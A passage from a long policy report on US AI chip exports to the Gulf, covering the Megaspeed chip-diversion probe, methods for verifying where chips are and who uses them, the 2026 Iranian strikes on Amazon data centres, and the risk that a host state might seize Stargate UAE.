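Nvidia also visited Megaspeed's data centres, where its staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to inventory details that US officials received. Epoch AI says the Bloomberg investigation suggested that the Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. In mid-November 2025 it said the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

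Both accounts could be true if the remaining chips were in the warehouses. Nvidia declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number its staff hadn't seen in the data centres. An outsider would need the serial numbers from both places to check, and Nvidia has not published them. At the December 2026 hearing, Warren accused Huang of lying about having counted every Megaspeed chip. Huang told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, though he accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

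In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted hardware another way, through loan documents. A company in Shanghai had offered a GB300 server as security for a loan, and the documents listed the server's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the server. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. The Shanghai company says it provided services to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed had used images of the data centre project in a presentation to investors. But Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to the site, and that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The documents are good evidence that a restricted server reached Shanghai, but they don't show who sent it.

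On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One is a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS did not claim to have established that any of the seven had diverted chips, and Alibaba denies ever doing so. The joint statement a week earlier had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

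Suppliers now need a licence to supply Megaspeed, and BIS will normally refuse it, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the blacklisting would have little effect because BIS had left out a footnote extending such bans to goods made abroad, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. BIS rejects this argument. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* also points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

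BIS blacklisted Megaspeed 26 months after its first known visit. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation for the delay, and Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's investigation, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Whatever caused the delay, an inspection does little good if the government takes two years to act on its suspicions, because by then a diverted chip would have done much of its most valuable work.

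Chips should be easier to count in the Gulf, because most will be in a few very large buildings with known owners. But BIS had help from Singapore's police, who had no obvious stake in Megaspeed. The UAE's national security adviser could presumably get an American inspector into any data centre in Abu Dhabi, but he also chairs G42, so he has a stake in the result.

### Who is using them?

Counting chips, however accurately, doesn't show who is using them. An inspector could find all 35,000 of G42's chips in place while a company in Shenzhen was renting every one of them over a network. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China this way, and noted that this was not necessarily illegal at the time. Megaspeed leased capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites, and Nvidia described Megaspeed's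 services as permitted cloud activity. Even if Nvidia had found every missing Blackwell chip, the US government would still have had to find out who was using them.

To check that the promises are kept, an auditor needs the operator's customer files, invoices and access logs. One useful test is whether the hours add up. A site with 35,000 chips has about 307 million chip-hours to sell in a year. Suppose invoices account for 290 million and maintenance and idle time for another 10 million. The remaining 7 million would be enough to run about 800 chips all year for someone who doesn't appear in the accounts. The auditor could then compare the invoices with bank payments, since an operator can alter its own records more easily than a bank's.

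Electricity readings provide a rough independent check. At about 1.9 kilowatts each, 35,000 busy chips draw about 67 megawatts, so an operator could hardly claim that half of them were idle if the meter showed full load. But 300 chips draw less than 0.6 megawatts, and the cooling system's consumption could vary by more than that between a cool morning and a hot afternoon. Meters on individual servers would be more sensitive. In Abu Dhabi the state's utilities supply the power, so the host already has the whole site's reading, which an American inspector would have to request.

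These tests can expose a customer the operator has hidden, but not a front company that pays its bills, because its computing hours appear in the accounts under a plausible name. To find out who is behind the company, an auditor has to repeat the operator's ownership checks, perhaps with information from banks or intelligence agencies that the operator didn't have.

G42's pilot tracking system would be far better than an annual audit if its readings were accurate. But G42 would supply the readings itself, and the scheme is apparently voluntary.

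BIS has made reporting a condition elsewhere. In November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempted American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In July it had attached no such condition to the approvals for American companies in the UAE.

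### What are they computing?

The operator's usage records can suggest that a customer is training a large model, but the customer can give an innocent explanation for most patterns. An inspector could test the explanation by repeating part of the work. The customer would hand over the program, the training data and copies of the model saved during the run. The inspector would choose a short stretch of the run at random, repeat it on trusted machines, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. It wouldn't match exactly, because large calculations on many chips produce slightly different results each time. A customer who had lied about the data or the program would probably fail the test. But few companies would let an outsider see all this material, and the test covers only the runs they declare.

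Attestation can identify the software on a chip without revealing the customer's data. But the same training program can produce a translation model or a model for breaking into computers, depending on that data. The inspector also has to know about every chip, because an operator could provide valid attestations from 34,000 chips and leave out the other 1,000. And both sides have to trust the chip maker's keys, but Emirati officials may not be comfortable with evidence that only an American company can vouch for.

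The confidential computing that hides OpenAI's weights from the host could also hide a customer's forbidden training run from the operator. A site could limit confidential computing to programs that an inspector had approved in advance. That would suit a site that runs a few finished models but would be a nuisance where hundreds of customers change their programs every day.

Better hardware might ease this conflict. The sealed second processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could also enforce rules on use, for example by counting the operations in a training run and stopping the run at an agreed ceiling. It could report only that the customer had stayed below the ceiling, so the inspector would never see the code or the data. The processors would have to share their counts, because otherwise a customer could evade the ceiling by dividing one run among many chips.

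A rule for a machine has to be precise, however. Counting operations is fairly easy, but no one knows how to write a rule that reliably recognises military research. The parties would also have to agree on who could change the rules. If the US government could change them alone, it could restrict chips that a Gulf company had already paid for, and the UAE would have good reason to refuse such chips. The hardware doesn't exist yet, so neither side has had to decide who would have that power.

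### Has anyone copied the weights?

An inspector can spot a stolen chip by its empty slot, but copying a model leaves the original file in place and unchanged. The inspector can look only for traces of the copying, such as an unusual request for a decryption key, a large outgoing transfer, a broken seal or a storage drive missing from the inventory. A careful thief would try to avoid or erase these traces. If the host state removed a server, examined it and put it back, the company might find a broken seal or no trace.

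The company can make its logs harder to erase by sending them to the United States as the machines write them, so that nobody in Abu Dhabi can alter the copies. It can also count its storage drives and destroy old ones in front of witnesses. These steps help against an insider who uses the normal system, but much less against someone who attaches equipment directly to the hardware, because the system may have nothing to log.

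Proof of a theft sometimes appears later. If a stolen model turns up on sale, its developer may recognise it from its mistakes, or from unusual answers that the developer trained into it as a fingerprint. But the developer needs access to the stolen model to do this, and a government that used it only inside its own intelligence service might never reveal it.

Inspectors might find evidence that someone has copied a model, but no inspection can prove that nobody has, so it makes more sense to inspect the protections. For example, the company could hire specialists to try to steal a worthless model of the same size from the working site. If they succeeded, the company would know what to repair. If they failed, it would have some evidence that the protections can stop attackers of similar skill, though not a state with its own laboratory.

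### Evidence from outside the building

Much of what the public knows about chip diversion comes from people who have not inspected data centres. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

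American prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China, according to Epoch AI. C4ADS's two totals come to only 0.6 percent of that. The group says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, and it calls for meaningful checks on buyers after a sale. Public records seem useful for finding smuggling routes, but much less useful for estimating how many chips have passed along them.

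Outside evidence can also point to how chips are used, which their serial numbers would not reveal. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary in November 2026, citing reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

A whistleblower or an intercepted message may be the only evidence that weights were stolen, and neither requires the site owner's consent. But a foreign technician in Abu Dhabi who reported the host state would risk losing their visa and perhaps being arrested, and one who had helped with the theft would be confessing to it. Companies could make reporting safer by giving staff a contact in the United States and promising to move them out of the host country. Intelligence agencies often can't reveal how they learned something, so the US government might know of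 a theft but be unable to prove it to the UAE, or even to tell the company much about it.

### Why both sides resist inspection

Inspection requires access to things that the host and the companies each want to keep from the other. Anyone with enough access to establish exactly what a machine is doing could probably also steal data from it. Emirati ministries are likely to be customers, and an American who studied the usage logs could learn which agency was working on what. The UAE is already wary of the CLOUD Act, and since the Iranian strikes it also has reason to guard the plans of its power and cooling systems. OpenAI and Oracle don't want Emirati inspectors near the weights or the software that runs them.

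An independent auditor might be acceptable to both sides, and the Emirati ambassador promised "third-party validation" in 2025. But an auditor whom G42 chooses and pays has an interest in keeping the contract. A joint American and Emirati team would be more credible, because each side's members could watch the other's.

The two sides can also limit what inspectors learn. Inspectors could read serial numbers with a scanner that both sides had examined beforehand and that showed only whether a number was on the list. They could receive the total hours for each class of customer without the names, and ask for names only if the totals didn't add up. Arms-control researchers have designed similar instruments to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. This approach works well for counting chips because serial numbers are not especially sensitive. It is harder to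 apply to checks on training, where the code and data that an inspector needs are often what the customer wants to protect.

The US government adds to the secrecy by withholding its security requirements for G42 and Humain. In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute proposed that the Commerce Department publish them. He mainly wanted to give chip makers and data centre operators enough certainty to invest. He also argued that public standards would hold all trusted partners to the same rules on physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries.

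Publishing the requirements would also make checking easier. At present, a journalist or a member of Congress who learned that G42 had skipped an audit couldn't tell whether it had broken a promise. Attackers would study the published requirements, but the catalogue of security controls that G42 says it follows is already public, and a rule that every server must have a tamper seal doesn't reveal the type of seal or the guards' timetable. The department could still keep the dates of unannounced visits secret.

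Soliman also wanted a clear delivery timetable, so that chips would arrive just as a building was ready for them. He worried that chips lose value while they wait. A timetable would also help inspectors, because fewer chips would sit in boxes as they did in Malaysia. No public record shows where the chips that reached the UAE in May 2026 are now.

Publishing the requirements would still not show whether anyone was meeting them. The Commerce Department would also have to release some results, such as how many chips its inspectors had checked and how many they couldn't find. It could say, for example, that inspectors had looked for 3,000 of 35,000 chips and found them all, without revealing anything about any customer or model.

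The July rule has made Soliman's proposal less useful for the UAE, because new chips for the approved recipients arrive without licence conditions. The proposal now applies mainly to Humain and to chips that arrived in the UAE under earlier licences. If BIS wanted inspections at G42's newer sites, it would first have to write the requirement, which it could do when deciding whether to extend G42's approval beyond April 2027.

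## What happens if the site is attacked or seized?

Encryption, customer checks and inspections work only while the building is standing and its operator controls it. In 2026 Iran disabled several of Amazon's Gulf data centres. No Gulf government is publicly known to have seized an American data centre, but Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that a host government could.

### The attacks of 2026

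The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The sites lost power and Amazon moved work to other regions, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian summary of CNN reporting.

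AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centres. Customers who keep copies in two zones should survive the loss of one. Business Standard's *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone* reports that disruption to a second zone in Bahrain in April took the whole region out of service. Most customers had left by then, because after the March strike Amazon had advised them to move.

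On 15 September Amazon announced that it couldn't restore the Bahrain region, or the data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Separate zones protect well against accidents, since a fire or flood rarely strikes two at once. But an enemy can choose to attack both, so a backup within range of the same missiles gives much less protection than it seems to.

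A ceasefire in June did not last. On 21 July, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (Altawell, 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Iranian media presented the strike as retaliation for an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant (Daily Pakistan, *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes*). Three days later, the IRGC claimed to have destroyed an Amazon building that it said was used to gather intelligence for the US military (Newsit, *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης*, in Greek). Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed either claim at the time. Even if both are true, the strikes may have changed little, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been out of service since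 April.

There is no public report of a strike on Stargate UAE. But in April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming it as a potential target, with a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which had not been public knowledge. Iran has targeted the base during the war.

Iran's threats have continued. On 12 October Express News' *جنگ دوبارہ چھڑی تو خلیج میں امریکی ڈیٹا سینٹرز* (2026) reported that Iran had warned it would destroy American data centres and AI facilities in the Gulf if the war resumed. At the end of November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could strike American data centres still under construction, and that this would cause an economic crisis worse than the one in 1929. He named no sites, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest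 Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* calls the economic prediction unsubstantiated. The analysts CNN consulted largely agreed, and thought that sustained attacks could seriously harm Gulf economies but would largely spare the American one. One of them, Verineia Codrean of the consultancy EUROATLAS, pointed out that even a fully powered data centre is useless to the outside world without reliable connections. Iran could therefore interrupt Stargate UAE's service by cutting cables, without hitting the building.

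Iran also has a legal argument for such attacks. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, argues that a data centre loses its civilian immunity if it serves military aims as well as the economy. The law of war is stricter. The site must make an effective contribution to military action, its destruction must offer a definite military advantage, and the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians. A commercial data centre with one small military customer might well fail that test. But if the UAE's armed forces put their own chips in the same buildings as OpenAI's, Iran's argument will be easier to make.

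### A dispersed and buried campus

Emirati officials began reviewing the 5 GW campus soon after the first attacks. Six people described the likely changes to Reuters in September. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection against air attack, and the rest would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering putting some data centres underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, about 200 km from Abu Dhabi. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. It probably includes blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling as well.

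G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review". It did not deny the redesign. Both accounts could be true, since the first phase is under construction and the later ones are still only planned. Reuters couldn't find out how close the officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

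Rock protects an underground site's servers well, but the site still needs cooling equipment on the surface to release their heat, as well as transformers and power lines. Iran could shut the site down by hitting these. The chips and data would probably survive, and the operator could restart after repairs. An outage of that kind would have been much less harmful to Amazon's customers in Bahrain than the one they had.

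Spreading the campus over several sites makes a total loss much less likely but some loss more likely. Suppose there are ten sites and each has a 5 percent chance of being hit in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is hit is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Losing one site hardly matters for inference, because the other nine can keep answering requests. A training run that uses all ten would stop, and the operator would have to restart it from the last saved copy with fewer chips.

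Training across several sites can also be slower. Take a model with 1.05 trillion weights, trained at two sites. After every step, each site has to send the other its proposed changes to the weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 2.1 terabytes, or 16.8 trillion bits, and

exchange time = bits to send ÷ capacity of the link

A link carrying 10 terabits per second would complete each exchange in 1.7 seconds, and one carrying 1 terabit per second would take 17 seconds. If each step takes 10 seconds of calculation and the chips have to wait for the exchange, the faster link makes the run 17 percent longer. The slower link makes it 2.7 times as long, so a 17-day run would take about 46 days.

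Distance alone adds only about a millisecond of delay for sites 200 km apart. The builders could avoid most of the remaining delay by laying enough fibre, but they would then have to protect the fibre too. Developers can also let each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges results. This greatly reduces the traffic, but the model may learn less from the same amount of compute.

Every extra site also needs its own guards and, according to Zanon in The National, its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling. Air defences would have to cover a larger area unless the UAE put the sites near existing bases, which are targets themselves.

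Inspectors could still draw one random sample from all the sites, but they would need more teams to visit every site on the same day. People outside the government would also find it harder to follow the project, because satellite images can't show how many servers are inside a mountain, and any site hidden from Iran would be hidden from them too.

After an attack, an operator could report chips as destroyed when someone had actually taken them. To rule this out, inspectors would have to search the wreckage for serial numbers, possibly while fighting continued.

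### Could the host take the machines?

Amodei made the best-known argument about seizure in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer.

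In the essay, Amodei ranks the groups he fears might use such a system to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI. Non-democratic countries with large data centres are third, just ahead of AI companies. Most of these countries have no company that can develop a frontier model, but some have data centres large enough to run one at scale, often built by companies from democracies. Their governments "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI for their own ends.

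He considers this a smaller danger than China, because a government that seized a data centre couldn't advance the frontier. He accepts in a footnote that such sites could help democracies compete with China and that they pose little risk unless they are very large, but he advises caution about building very large ones in countries with weaker legal protections. He doesn't name the UAE in this passage, although a 5 GW campus would surely count as very large.

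Amodei has a commercial interest in the question because restrictions on large Gulf sites would hurt OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. But Anthropic has also taken Gulf money. According to EnterpriseAM, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX co-led its $30 billion funding round in February 2026, a month after the essay. Support for building in democracies also comes from outside AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued that a coalition of democracies sharing their land, power and capital would be better placed to govern AI on democratic terms.

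Perhaps the best reply to Amodei is that the UAE doesn't need to seize anything, because the July 2026 rule already lets its government and armed forces import advanced chips without a licence. If it wants AI for its security services, it can buy the chips openly and keep its suppliers. This is a reason to worry less about a seizure, but it doesn't address Amodei's wider concern about non-democratic governments running very capable AI.

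A seizure would also be expensive for the host government. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens. A government that took OpenAI's machines would frighten other foreign companies and could expect no more American chips. These losses might not deter a ruler if AI became as powerful as Amodei expects, because controlling it might then seem worth more than all the lost investment.

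The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to how Amodei frames the danger. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz writes that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He supports export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial approach will turn out well. His point helps explain why a host state might want control over machines it depends on, though it doesn't make a seizure less likely.

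A seizure may be more likely to begin with an emergency order than with a sudden takeover. If the war with Iran resumed, the UAE could order the operators to give its armed forces priority on the chips for as long as the emergency lasted. The US government might approve, since the two countries would be fighting the same enemy. OpenAI could then find it hard to say when the emergency had ended.

### What the state would hold on the first day

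Suppose the UAE took over the completed 1 GW cluster with its machines intact:

| | On the first day | In the following months |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Several hundred thousand | Some fail, with no official replacements |
| Power and cooling | Working, with Emirati utilities in control | Imported parts become harder to get |
| Freely available models | Ready to download and run | New versions, if developers keep publishing them |
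| OpenAI's weights | Encrypted copies on drives, readable copies in running machines | Increasingly out of date |
| Decryption keys | Those in running machines, and any spares on site | No new ones without help from an insider |
| Software | Everything already on the servers | No fixes or support from suppliers |
| Staff | G42's engineers and local contractors | Foreign specialists leave or refuse to work |

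The state could probably get freely available models running within days or weeks. G42's cloud business employs people who know how to operate such machines, and much of the software for running these models is also free.

The lack of spare parts would be a weak protection at first. If 10 percent of the chips failed each year, a site with 350,000 would still have 315,000 after one year and about 207,000 after five. The lack of OpenAI's weights would matter more, but only while OpenAI's models were much better than the free ones. A seized data centre would therefore become more useful as free models improved.

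### Keys, erasure and locks

If OpenAI kept the decryption keys in the United States, the state couldn't restart the models, so it would want to keep the machines running while its specialists tried to extract the weights. It could also cut the connection to the United States before OpenAI could send a shutdown command.

OpenAI could prepare for this by giving each machine a key that expired unless a server in the United States renewed it. Choosing how long the key should last is difficult. If it lasted an hour, an Iranian attack on the cables would shut the site down within an hour. If it lasted a week, the site would survive many cable faults, but a state that seized it would have up to a week to work on machines that were still running. That state might also find a way to interfere with the clock that determines when the key expires. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it uses keys that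 expire.

Operators can also erase at least the stored data today. If a drive is encrypted, deleting the key takes seconds and makes the contents unreadable. The weights in a chip's memory disappear when the power goes off. But someone has to give the command, and if the connection is down, that person has to be in Abu Dhabi, where the state could arrest them for it. Hardware that wipes its own keys when opened would avoid this problem, but for AI chips it is still only a proposal.

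None of these measures disables the chips, which would still run any other model. Disabling them remotely would require the manufacturer to build in a lock. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned it about back doors, Nvidia said that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, because few foreign governments would buy chips that Washington could switch off. A lock would also create a security risk, since a hacker who gained control of it could shut down data centres anywhere.

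As far as is publicly known, nobody can remotely disable the chips themselves once they are in Abu Dhabi. The operator can shut down the servers it manages while it still has a connection, but the state could start them again with different software. Suppliers can also refuse repairs and updates, but this would take much longer to have an effect.

### Moving the work elsewhere

Amazon's experience suggests that customers can move their work to safety if they start early. Those who moved it out of Bahrain between March and April kept their data, while some who stayed lost theirs. OpenAI could redirect questions from users in the UAE to data centres in other countries within minutes if those sites had enough spare capacity.

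A training run is harder to move. A saved copy of an unfinished run holds other numbers besides the weights, and might take up about 14 bytes per weight. For a model with 1.05 trillion weights, that is 14.7 terabytes. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second would take a little over three hours, while a missile from Iran arrives in minutes. If the site limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day to stop thieves from copying the weights, sending the file would take four years. The company would therefore need a separate, closely guarded route for sending copies abroad throughout the run.

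Local law can also make it harder for customers to move data somewhere safer in a crisis, because Gulf states require organisations to keep sensitive data inside the country (Tiền Phong, *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft). Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs proposes that Gulf states keep copies of important data outside the Middle East while retaining legal control over them.

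### Embassies for data

Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM. A 2017 treaty between the two countries makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy's. If Russia invaded Estonia, the Estonian government could still recover its records.

The UAE has been "at the forefront of the conversation" about such arrangements, Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM, but no Gulf state had one as of late October 2026. Marks thinks the main obstacle is that the host has to accept sensitive work it can't see on its territory, and he expects a simpler emergency arrangement to come first. Yasir Atalan of CSIS expects progress to depend on reciprocity.

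These proposals would protect Gulf data abroad, but American companies need protection for their servers in the Gulf. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed such protection in a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's law.

A similar arrangement for Stargate UAE would probably need a treaty between the United States and the UAE, because OpenAI is a company and can't claim a state's immunity. The treaty could bar Emirati officials from the server halls without American consent, which would make secret searches and wartime requisition clearly illegal. Without a treaty, a state can generally expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it pays compensation, but compensation wouldn't make copied weights secret again. The UAE would have reasons to hesitate, because its own agencies' data would sit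 in rooms it couldn't enter, controlled by a country whose CLOUD Act it already distrusts.

Even a clear treaty might not stop a determined government. In 1979 militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages, and Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation although international law protected the building. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iran in May 1980, but the hostages did not go home until January 1981.

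## Who has leverage over whom once the machines are running?

A seizure would end the partnership, so in most disputes the UAE and the United States are more likely to threaten each other with smaller losses. A government has leverage if the other side believes its threat and can't easily avoid the loss. The other side will doubt a threat if carrying it out would badly hurt the government that made it. A loss that takes two years to build up also puts little pressure on anyone in a two-week crisis.

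### What the United States could withhold

| American action | How soon it would hurt | Cost to the United States | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let G42's approval lapse, or take a company off the approved list | Days to impose, months to hurt | Lost chip sales | Yes, for G42 |
| Stop all new chips | One to three years | Lost sales, half-empty American projects, an opening for China | Yes, since it held chips back in 2025 |
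| Stop software support | Weeks to months | Suppliers look unreliable everywhere | Only in a serious dispute |
| Order American operators to stop serving the UAE | Hours to days | Lost revenue and worried foreign customers | For a single customer, yes; for the whole country, hardly |
| Reduce military protection | Days in wartime, otherwise years | Danger to American troops and bases | Hardly, while Iran threatens both countries |

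The US government has leverage over G42 because the company's approval ends in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. It has similar leverage over Saudi Arabia's Humain. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that BIS can revoke Humain's licence for a specific product or user.

In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It said it might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower export status. The UAE has more to lose than most countries, since BIS raised its status only in July.

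BIS can also act against a single data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it can impose a licence requirement by informing a supplier that its chips pose an unacceptable risk of serving Chinese companies above the limit. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about the rule on later changes of use. BIS therefore has some power over chips that are already running, but only over who rents them.

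The United States had some success with this kind of pressure before G42 received its chips. A G42 representative told the CSIS group that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched the Huawei equipment being removed. G42 also gave up its shares in Chinese companies, but Bloomberg reported that they went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees.

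The UAE would probably miss American military protection first. It has been a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a status that only India shares. While Iran is threatening the country with missiles, air defence matters more than the next delivery of chips. But weaker defences would also expose the American troops stationed at Al Dhafra, close to Stargate UAE.

### Orders to American operators

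The fastest way for the US government to stop the services at Stargate UAE would be to give orders to OpenAI and Oracle. Under international law, a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work. Washington could order the two operators to suspend one customer, hand over records or stop serving the whole country, and they could do much of this from the United States within hours.

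Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how widely the United States could use this power. They examined 775 data-centre projects, worth $360 billion in total, in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American-operated share of investment was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of the total investment, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its projects.

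The 48 percent figure is rough because the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing power and counted planned projects along with finished ones. They also could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, so the true American share could be considerably higher. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals.

Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim over a data centre isn't the same as control of it. The UAE could order OpenAI to continue a service that Washington had ordered it to stop. OpenAI would probably obey Washington, since its headquarters are in the United States, but its staff in Abu Dhabi could face the consequences.

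An order from Washington to shut off a friendly country would also be expensive for American companies, because every other foreign customer would wonder whether it might be next. An order to suspend one barred customer would cause much less alarm, so it is a more believable threat.

### What the UAE could withhold

| Emirati action | How soon it would hurt | Cost to the UAE | Is the threat credible? |
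|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power or close the site | Minutes | Lost services, frightened investors, probably no more chips | Hardly |
| Delay visas, permits and grid connections | Weeks to months | Small | Yes |
| Withhold new investment | Months | Lost returns and American goodwill | Yes, in part |
| Restrict the use of military bases | Days to months | Weaker defence against Iran | For some missions, perhaps |
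| Turn to other suppliers | Years | Worse chips, and probably the loss of American ones | For models, yes; for chips, hardly |

Cutting the power would hurt the UAE's own ministries and companies along with OpenAI, so delays would be a more practical way to apply pressure. An official could hold an engineer's visa application for a month, and nobody could easily prove that the delay was deliberate. Such delays would matter most while the later buildings are still under construction.

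Emirati money is harder to assess. In the Federal Register, BIS valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and the UAE has pledged another $1.4 trillion. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But no Gulf investor holds as much as 5 percent of Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM's account of the company's October 2026 filing to list its shares. Existing investors expect Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, which would make a 5 percent stake worth at least $75 billion, so a Gulf fund could own tens of billions of dollars in shares and still have very little say in how the company is run.

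Selling those shares would not take back the money Anthropic has already received. Refusing to invest again would probably hurt more, because AI companies keep needing capital for new data centres. EnterpriseAM argues that this gives the Trump administration a strong reason to maintain the supply of chips while AI is holding up the American stock market.

Investing in America also makes the UAE more vulnerable, because the US government could freeze Emirati assets there much more easily than the UAE could withdraw them. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, and an American court can give orders about the machines at either site without Abu Dhabi's help.

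The UAE could avoid American export controls by switching suppliers only if it bought Chinese chips, since AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals as Nvidia. Such a deal is conceivable because China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 by the Emirati government's estimate. But one Emirati strategist told the CSIS group, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.," and the group judged that China couldn't yet match the American combination of chips, models and cloud services at scale.

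The UAE has more choice in models. MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data centre whose main tenant is the French AI company Mistral. Just Security sees this as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside America and China. A French model could replace some of OpenAI's services, but it would still need advanced chips.

The UAE's best protection may be the American companies that profit from the arrangement. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own part of G42 and have influence in Washington. Amazon, Oracle and OpenAI would lose business too if the chips stopped. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute calls this a "lock-in effect" and finds it hard to imagine a complete reversal of American policy, even with Democrats in control of part of Congress.

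### The stake in the Trump family's crypto company

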